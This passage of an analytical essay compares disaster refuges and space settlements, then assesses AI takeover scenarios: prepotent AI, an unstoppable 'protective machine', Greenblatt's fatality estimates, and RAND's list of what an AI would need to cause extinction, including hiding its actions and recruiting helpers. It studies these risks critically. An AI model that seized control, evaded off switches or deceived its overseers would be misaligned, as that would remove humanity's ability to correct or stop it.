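| If something breaks | Before a catastrophe, outside staff can help or everyone can leave | Advice can arrive by radio, but help takes months |
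| If funding stops | The government can close it | Bringing everyone home would cost billions |

Writers on this question came to agree that people should build refuges on Earth first, because these offer nearly as much protection as settlements in space for much less money. The main remaining argument for space was that a government could abandon a refuge on Earth after one bad budget, and it would then be useless in a catastrophe fifty years later.

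Their cost estimate for the refuge on Earth is much too low. They took the cost of the world's largest office building, about $1 billion in today's money, and divided it by 4,000 families. The resulting $250,000 per family leaves out the farms, power and medical facilities that they mention a refuge would also need. William Dempster, chief engineer of the Biosphere 2 project in Arizona, warned them that a sealed structure that must also supply its own energy and outside conditions is "orders of magnitude more challenging".

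The plan for using the refuge also limits which dangers it covers. Residents would come and go in safe times, and the doors would close only in an emergency. That would work for a volcanic winter, which gives people weeks or months to act. It would work less well for a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, because a resident might bring it in before the doors closed. A refuge with a permanent crew under strict quarantine would be safer, but it would cost more and be much less pleasant to live in.

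Nick D and Rob S want several countries to each design and build their own refuges, so that one mistake wouldn't ruin them all. They also want sites chosen partly for political stability and distance from natural disasters.

An inhabited island is a cheaper kind of refuge because the people, farms and schools are already there. New Zealand has about five million people, enough to sustain a fairly modern economy by the Office of Technology Assessment's rough standard. It is also one of the places where farming might continue through a nuclear winter, and it could close its borders in a pandemic. But it imports much of its fuel, machinery and medicine. Evaluators comparing islands should therefore consider how each would manage without shipping, as well as how far it is from likely targets.

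### The missing oxygen in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 shows how a refuge can fail because of a problem nobody anticipated. In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves for two years inside a three-acre greenhouse containing a small rainforest and other miniature ecosystems. The plants, soil and people were supposed to keep the air breathable. But as Nick D and Rob S recount, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to 14.5% over 16 months. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic, and outside staff pumped in oxygen that had been delivered as a liquid.

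According to a 1993 New York Times report that they quote, the cause was too much organic material, such as peat and compost, in the soil. Bacteria fed on this material and multiplied, using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide.

Rich soil grows more food, but in a sealed building its bacteria also used up oxygen the crew needed. The mistake would have been hard to notice by checking food and air separately, because the soil was good for the crops. Outside, the atmosphere is far too large for the bacteria in one garden to change, so people had no reason to learn about this dependency until they built a place with a small, closed air supply.

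Similarly, the trees grew too weak to hold up their own weight, because trees develop strength by resisting wind and there was none inside.

The length of the trial also mattered. Oxygen fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points a month, so after three months it would have been at 19.7%, which might not have alarmed anyone. If the decline had continued at that rate for two years, oxygen would have reached about 11%. A refuge that has to last for decades could have slower problems that even a two-year trial would miss.

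The rescue also depended on the outside world. After a real catastrophe, no lorry would have brought liquid oxygen. The crew could perhaps have opened the doors if the outside air was safe, but a crew on Mars could not have.

Sealed refuges may still be possible. Biosphere 2 was designed to reproduce several ecosystems at once, and a simpler building with machines to make oxygen might do better. People also learned about the soil problem without anyone dying. But an evaluator should give little weight to a claim that a sealed refuge is 95% reliable if nobody has run a similar one for a long time without outside help.

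### What a settlement off Earth would have to do

A settlement off Earth faces these difficulties with less room for error. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* estimates that a settlement of 1,000 people, growing by 1% a year, would need about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually. Making it locally would reduce freight but raise average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. MOXIE, an experimental device, has made up to 12 grams of oxygen an hour from the Martian atmosphere, while 1,000 people use about 35 kilograms an hour. Even if the settlement recycled 98% of its oxygen, it would need nearly 60 such devices running at their peak rate to replace the rest.

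Stores can cover only a temporary shortage. If the wastewater plant breaks down for ten days in every 35, it has to process waste at 1.4 times the normal rate during the other 25 days to keep up. If it can't, a larger tank would only delay the overflow.

A lasting settlement also needs children. Nobody knows whether people can carry healthy pregnancies in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, or whether children born there would grow up healthy and fertile. A settlement of healthy adults could run well for forty years and still die out with its founders. The paper describes several of the necessary experiments as achievable within 10 to 20 years but declines to give a date for an independent population.

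Even a successful settlement has to compete with other ways of reducing the risk of extinction. The paper compares them using three quantities. Let p be the chance that everyone on Earth dies over some period, q the chance that the settlement continues if that happens, and e the share of the risk that a programme on Earth would remove. A settlement that already exists then reduces the risk of extinction by p × q, and the programme on Earth reduces it by p × e. The settlement therefore has an advantage in resilience only if q is greater than e. If it also costs more, the advantage has to be large enough to justify the extra money:

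p × (q − e) > extra cost ÷ value placed on avoiding extinction

Suppose the extra cost is a thousandth of that value and the programme on Earth would remove half the risk. A settlement with a 90% chance of continuing is worth the money only if p is above 0.25%. If the chance is 60%, p has to be above 1%. If it is 50% or less, no value of p is high enough, and supporters have to appeal to other benefits, such as science.

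A settlement compares less well once building time is counted, because it saves nobody if the catastrophe comes before it is ready. The table is based on a 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies in the next century, with the risk spread evenly over the hundred years.

| Programme | Reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prevention that removes half the risk, starting now | 0.50 |
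| Settlement with a 90% chance of continuing, ready now | 0.90 |
| Settlement with a 90% chance of continuing, ready in 30 years | 0.63 |
| Settlement with a 60% chance of continuing, ready in 30 years | 0.42 |
| Settlement with a 5% chance of continuing, ready in 30 years | 0.035 |

To match this prevention programme, a settlement that takes 30 years to build would need about a 71% chance of continuing. If prevention also took ten years to start working, the settlement would need a 64% chance.

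The comparison counts only extinction, which favors the settlement. Halving a 1% risk to eight billion people also prevents 40 million expected deaths, while the settlement leaves everyone on Earth in as much danger as before. On a person-affecting view, the settlement is therefore worth very little. Someone who values the future lives that extinction would prevent could still prefer it. To prefer the 90% settlement that is ready in 30 years, they would have to value those future lives, in total, more than about 31 billion present ones, assuming that the settlers could eventually build as good a future as people on Earth would have had.

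The answer also depends on the danger. People may be able to deflect an asteroid if they find it early enough. NASA's DART spacecraft shortened a small asteroid's orbit around its companion by about 33 minutes. If sunlight is blocked, protected food production may save far more people than a distant settlement. The case for a settlement is stronger for dangers that nobody can prevent or shelter from on Earth, provided that those dangers don't reach the settlement too. Shared software, an infected crew or a war that spreads to the settlement could remove that advantage, and so could dependence on Earth for medicines or electronic controllers.

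A government could run both programmes. If it removed half the risk and also had the 90% settlement ready in 30 years, the remaining risk would be about 0.19%, assuming the settlement worked equally well against the remaining dangers. But the settlement would then remove only about 0.32 percentage points of risk instead of 0.63, because a backup adds less when Earth is better protected.

### A backup is not a justification

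Adding a refuge to serious efforts at prevention can only help, unless it encourages people to take risks or diverts money from something better. If the refuge's air supply fails after a catastrophe, the people inside die, but they would probably have died anyway. The fragility of survivors means we should expect less from such a refuge, but it doesn't make extinction more likely. The sceptics' claim that some-survivors strategies are too risky therefore doesn't apply here. Prevention plus a refuge also offers some protection to everybody else, so it isn't strictly a some-survivors strategy.

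If the money for a shelter is diverted from other work, we have to compare q and e again. Taking a billion dollars from disease surveillance to build a bunker may increase the risk of extinction, even if the bunker is sound.

How much a refuge encourages risk-taking is harder to measure. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside a refuge, and the refuge has a 60% chance of lasting. The refuge cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.4%. If leaders feel safer and behave more recklessly, this gain disappears once the chance of catastrophe reaches 2.5%. Expected deaths, however, rise with any increase in that chance. If it doubles to 2%, the risk of extinction is 0.8%, still lower than the 1% without the refuge, but expected deaths double from about 80 million to 160 million.

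Overconfidence makes this worse because leaders respond to how reliable they think a refuge is. If they accept a 2.5% chance of catastrophe because they believe the refuge has a 60% chance of lasting, but its true chance is 5%, the risk of extinction is almost 2.4%. They would have been safer with no refuge and their original caution.

Using a refuge to justify a dangerous act is different, because the extra danger is then part of the plan. Suppose a new technology has a 2% chance of killing everyone outside the refuge, while holding back leaves a 0.1% chance from other causes. The 60% refuge lowers the technology's extinction risk to 0.8%, so its supporters can truthfully say that the refuge removes more than half the danger. But the government could build the same refuge and still hold back, which would lower the risk to 0.04%. Using the technology is twenty times as risky as holding back,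 whether or not the refuge is built.

Supporters sometimes make the refuge look better by comparing their project with a world that has no refuge. Even then, the refuge would need a 95% chance of lasting for the project to match the risk of holding back. Their argument is stronger if the project is the only way to pay for the refuge, or if holding back is more dangerous than it seems. Both claims are about the alternatives and need their own evidence. The sceptics' claim is most convincing when that evidence is missing and the refuge is as untested as Biosphere 2 was in 1991.

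Kahn described civil defence as insurance in case deterrence and efforts to reduce tension failed, and said it should replace neither. He also wanted it to let the United States take a firmer line in a crisis, which made it a justification for taking risks as well as a backup. The same shelter could serve both purposes, so inspecting it wouldn't show why it was built. One safeguard is for a government to decide whether to take a risk as if it had no shelters, and then build them anyway. It might reject some risks worth taking, but it wouldn't be staking billions of lives on an untested refuge.

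## Judging AI strategies that would leave some people alive

People build refuges to outlast a catastrophe, but an AI system that took control of the Earth would still be in control when the survivors came out, and their lives would depend on what it did next. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity.

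There are two main reasons to hope that some people would survive such a system. Its builders might succeed in making it protect people, or they might fail and it might spare some people anyway.

### Where Critch and Krueger draw the line

Critch and Krueger call a system prepotent if it is both transformative and unstoppable. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes an AI that would be transformative but stoppable. By selling very cheap solar panels door to door, it might end the need for fossil fuels and change relations between countries, but people could stop it by not answering the door. A prepotent system would continue even if everyone on Earth agreed that it should stop. It wouldn't have to be smarter than people at everything, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smart.

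Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if the human species can't survive what it does. By this definition, a system that killed 99.9% of people but left a population of eight million to survive for as long as the Earth lasts would not be misaligned. Critch told an interviewer that he preferred the word "unsurvivable", but some early readers wanted "misaligned". He also said that choosing extinction as the threshold was a value judgement, though he still thinks the threshold is usefully concrete.

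A strategy that leaves some people alive therefore passes their test if the surviving community lasts. But their fragility argument gives us reason to doubt that it would, since an unstoppable system could keep changing the planet.

A system could also pass the test at first and fail it later. People who deploy AI that transforms the world may at first be able to reverse its effects. Once it becomes prepotent, they can't, though they may still have some influence over the direction of change. Once it becomes unsurvivable, they can no longer prevent extinction. A single system could go through all these stages while in use, so decades of safety under a prepotent system wouldn't prove that it would never become unsurvivable.

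Critch and Krueger leave open whether an AI system has "brought about" a disaster if it builds a second system that causes the disaster. The survivors would die either way, so a promise that they will stay alive has to cover anything the first system might build.

### A machine to protect people from themselves

Critch concludes that people should never build AI they can't stop. Many people he knows disagree. They think the best thing for humanity would be a very powerful machine that controls the Earth and keeps people safe, because humans might otherwise destroy themselves. Critch grants that this reasoning makes sense.

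Supporters see the lack of an off switch as an advantage, because it means no dictator or terrorist can stop the machine. It could guard against engineered plagues and nuclear war for centuries without depending on every future government to be sensible.

Critch thinks this is very dangerous to aim for, because people who tried and missed would certainly die. He also thinks humanity is safer with many off switches. If half of all people were killed, the other half would probably notice and do something about it, whereas a machine in charge of everything would be a single point of failure. Critch suspects that people might conclude, after enough thought, that a system they can't stop is wrong in itself. But he allows that he may be confused, and that making such a system safe could turn out to be easy.

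A less drastic option is to build highly beneficial AI that people can still stop. Critch and Krueger ask why people wouldn't do this, and point out that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Such AI would protect people less completely, since somebody might switch it off at the wrong moment. Supporters of an unstoppable protector would need to show that the extra protection is worth the extra danger.

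### Would an AI in control spare anyone?

Suppose instead that an AI takes control against its developers' intentions. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die on average and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he gives his reasons and a figure for most of the steps.

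Greenblatt expects that if an AI held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, its expanding industry would kill them as a by-product. But he thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight concern for people might therefore be enough for the AI to keep them alive.

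An AI might acquire such a concern in training. Or someone else, such as aliens the AI meets later, might offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because they predict the other will do the same.

He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be in too much of a hurry, be competing with other AIs that would overtake it if it paused, or never get around to keeping people alive, as people often fail to do small things they would like to do. Together, these figures give a chance of about 70% that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for an AI that doesn't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction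 from industrial expansion at 15%.

An AI's slight concern for people gives them much less protection during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead or drastically altered. Including the risk from industrial expansion, he puts the total chance of extinction at roughly 25%.

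### Why slight concern might not be enough

A reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrates slight concern for people with an imagined AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. It would therefore accept a delay to avoid killing them, as long as the delay lost it fewer than eight million stars.

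But even a billionth of everything the AI could reach might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. By the same scoring, that galaxy is worth 100 trillion points, about 12,500 times as much as everybody's lives, so the AI would let people die to get it. It would give up this small share to spare people only if extra stars matter less to it once it has billions of them, or if it cares about people more than this scoring assumes.

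The reader also doubts that the AI would care about people at all, and puts the chance that it would at no more than 10% to 15%. Developers skilled enough to make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover. An AI that learned this concern badly might fill the world with crude simulated humans who praise it all day. Aliens wouldn't necessarily help either, because they would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for the loss.

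In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it when they might build another AI to compete with it. He argues that people couldn't trade work for their safety, because a drone could do the work without payment. A commenter on the post agrees that a takeover could well kill billions, but puts the chance nearer to 50% than 99%.

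Soares's point is strongest while the AI's control is incomplete. A few thousand people without computers could hardly build a competitor, so they would be less of a threat to an AI that already had full control. It might still kill them for other reasons, and Greenblatt's estimate already includes killings that help an AI keep power.

His definitions also count some outcomes as survival that others would call extinction. He counts only extinctions that happen within 300 years of the takeover. He also doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, so humanity could survive by his definition with no living bodies. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but requires living members of *Homo sapiens* should therefore expect a chance of extinction at least as high as his. On the other hand, he counts some living people as dead, such as those whose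 minds the AI has rewired without their consent.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND. His team of three tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

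Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease or extreme climate change might kill everyone, although an AI would face major obstacles to achieving that with either one. For example, communities would isolate themselves once they recognised the danger. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. That is more optimistic than Rodriguez, who puts the turning point between 80,000 and 8,000 scattered survivors.

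According to the study, to cause human extinction an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later what to do with the survivors and take as long as it liked to do it.

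A commenter objects that RAND deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and that taking control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at this. The objection is fair to the study, but isolation and secrecy protect people much less against a ruler who can search for centuries than against an attacker who has limited time and faces resistance. RAND's findings are therefore better evidence about the first attack than about the years after a takeover.

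The claim about accidents has a similar limit. The expanding industry Greenblatt describes could kill everybody as a side effect. The RAND study gives good reason to doubt that a single disaster would kill everyone, but less reason to expect people to survive indefinitely on a planet that somebody else is rebuilding.

### Survival at another's discretion

Some survivors control the conditions they depend on. They can dig another well if theirs runs dry, and replace their leaders if they are incompetent. Others live under an AI system that could kill them without their being able to prevent it. They may have plenty of food and excellent medicine, but only as long as the system provides these or leaves people free to provide them.

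The second group's survival depends entirely on the system continuing to let them live. Their air, water and food aren't separate safeguards, because the system can take away all of them. Having many communities doesn't help either, because a system that stopped sparing people could kill everyone in all of them.

Depending on one condition can be safer than depending on many. A community that needs twenty independent conditions to survive, each 99% likely to hold for fifty years, has about an 82% chance that all of them will hold. People would be safer under a machine that was 99% certain to look after them for the same period. It might run the water supply better than they could and stop them from fighting one another. But it would be hard to know that the figure was 99%. Villagers can inspect and mend a pump, but they may not be able to see why a far more capable machine keeps them alive,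 or do anything if that reason disappears.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine two ways AI systems could lose their reason to keep people alive. In one, two AI systems keep the survivors entertained before killing them. The systems at first need people to run the economy, so the survivors' pleasant lives aren't evidence that the systems care about them. The survivors don't notice when the systems stop needing them, because they no longer have the power to investigate such things.

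In the other story, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work, and become the majority of both customers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than using the land for machines. People protest, but they don't have enough money or votes to change anything, and most of those who remain starve or die from other side effects within a few years. The missing condition here is bargaining power, which humans lose through ordinary business and politics.

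Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possibilities to avoid and don't estimate how likely either is. The stories are still useful for checking a guarantee. If an AI spares people because they are useful, the guarantee ends when they stop being useful. If it spares them because it hopes to trade with aliens, the guarantee may end if the aliens turn out not to care. Concern for the people themselves would be a more durable reason, if it survives any changes the AI makes to itself.

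### Alive, but without influence

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the loss of control as a disaster in its own right. They distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. People could be disempowered in this sense even if they were numerous, healthy and rich.

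People can hand decisions to machines without being permanently disempowered. They don't need to supervise everything an AI does, as long as they can set its important goals, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements. If they lose that ability, the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. Survivors of a takeover who have little influence might still recover it, so an evaluator needs separate evidence that they can't before calling their disempowerment permanent.

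Avoiding one disaster doesn't mean avoiding the others. Suppose a strategy has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 50% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a 36% chance of avoiding all three, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this because the outcomes can overlap. If extinction also counts as collapse and disempowerment, the true figure is between 40% and 50%. A supporter who mentioned only the 90% would leave out most of the risk.

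Disempowerment can also be a step towards extinction, even if people survive at first. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who has worked on gradual disempowerment expects that humanity could lose all its power and die out, suddenly or slowly. The researcher thinks this could be more likely than not unless people change course.

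### The protective system, step by step

The protective machine is a real proposal, and its supporters could add that even if it goes wrong, it will probably care enough about people to keep a few of them alive. To evaluate this claim, suppose the machine has a 90% chance of working as intended, in which case it prevents every other catastrophe and nobody dies. It has a 10% chance of going wrong and taking control on its own terms. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how often such a machine would fail.

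The evaluator first has to define survival and set a time frame. Here, survival means that some people are still alive after 300 years, the period used in Greenblatt's notes. He estimates a 10% chance of takeover and a 25% chance of extinction if one happens, which gives an extinction risk of 2.5%. If his sceptical reader is right that there is only about a 10% chance the AI would care at all, the risk is about 9%, assuming that everyone dies unless it cares.

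Neither figure comes close to meeting the limits that people have proposed. On Greenblatt's estimate, the machine's chance of going wrong would have to be below about 1.1% to meet even the 0.28% limit from *The Economics of p(doom)*, and below four in 10 million to meet Price's limit of one in 10 million.

Supporters may reply that refusing to build the machine is dangerous too. Suppose that without it, humanity has a 3% chance of driving itself extinct over the same 300 years, and that AI that people can switch off would halve this risk.

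| Option | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Could people stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective machine, with Greenblatt's estimates | 2.5% | 400 million | No |
| Protective machine, with the reader's estimate | 9% | At least 720 million | No |
| No protective system | 3% | 240 million | There is none |
| Protective AI with an off switch | 1.5% | 120 million | Yes |

With Greenblatt's estimates, the unstoppable machine carries a slightly lower risk of extinction than having no protection, but it causes more deaths on average. With the reader's estimate, it is worse on both measures. AI with an off switch does better than either option. The unstoppable machine would have a lower extinction risk than AI with an off switch only if the danger from other causes were above 5% with Greenblatt's estimates, or 18% with the reader's.

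If failure always meant extinction, a 10% chance of failure would mean a 10% chance of extinction. By Greenblatt's estimates, the promise of some survivors lowers the risk of extinction from the machine to 2.5%. Reducing the chance of failure itself to 2.5% would help the species just as much, and it would also save people who would die even if a few others survived.

The promise helps protect the distant future only if survivors could still build a good one. If every surviving community eventually recovered, someone who cares about the distant future would prefer the machine to no protection once they valued that future at more than 32 billion present lives. However, Greenblatt thinks a takeover would probably make the future much less good even if people survived it. If survivors living at the machine's discretion could never build the future this person hopes for, the chance of losing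 that future would be 10% with the machine and 3% without it, so the machine would not be the better choice however much this person valued the future.

Even a machine that works perfectly would leave people unable to stop it. Its builders might give everyone a say in its goals, but people would keep that say only as long as the machine allowed it. Someone content with a safe and comfortable life may not mind, but anyone who cares about humanity governing itself could reasonably reject the machine before looking at any of the probabilities.

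This assumes that people can choose not to build the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the default course of AI development is unacceptably likely to cause human extinction, and that governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities and prepare for international agreements. Without the ability to halt these activities, a careless developer might build the AI after a careful one refuses.

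Vermeer opposes shutting AI down, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. This argument supports keeping useful AI, much of which could have an off switch, but it doesn't show that people need a system they can't stop.

An unstoppable machine is also harder to test than a refuge. Volunteers can live in a sealed building for two years and open the door if the air goes bad, but nobody could stop a full-power trial of the protective machine. Its builders could test a weaker version with an off switch, but that wouldn't show how the machine would behave once they could no longer switch it off.
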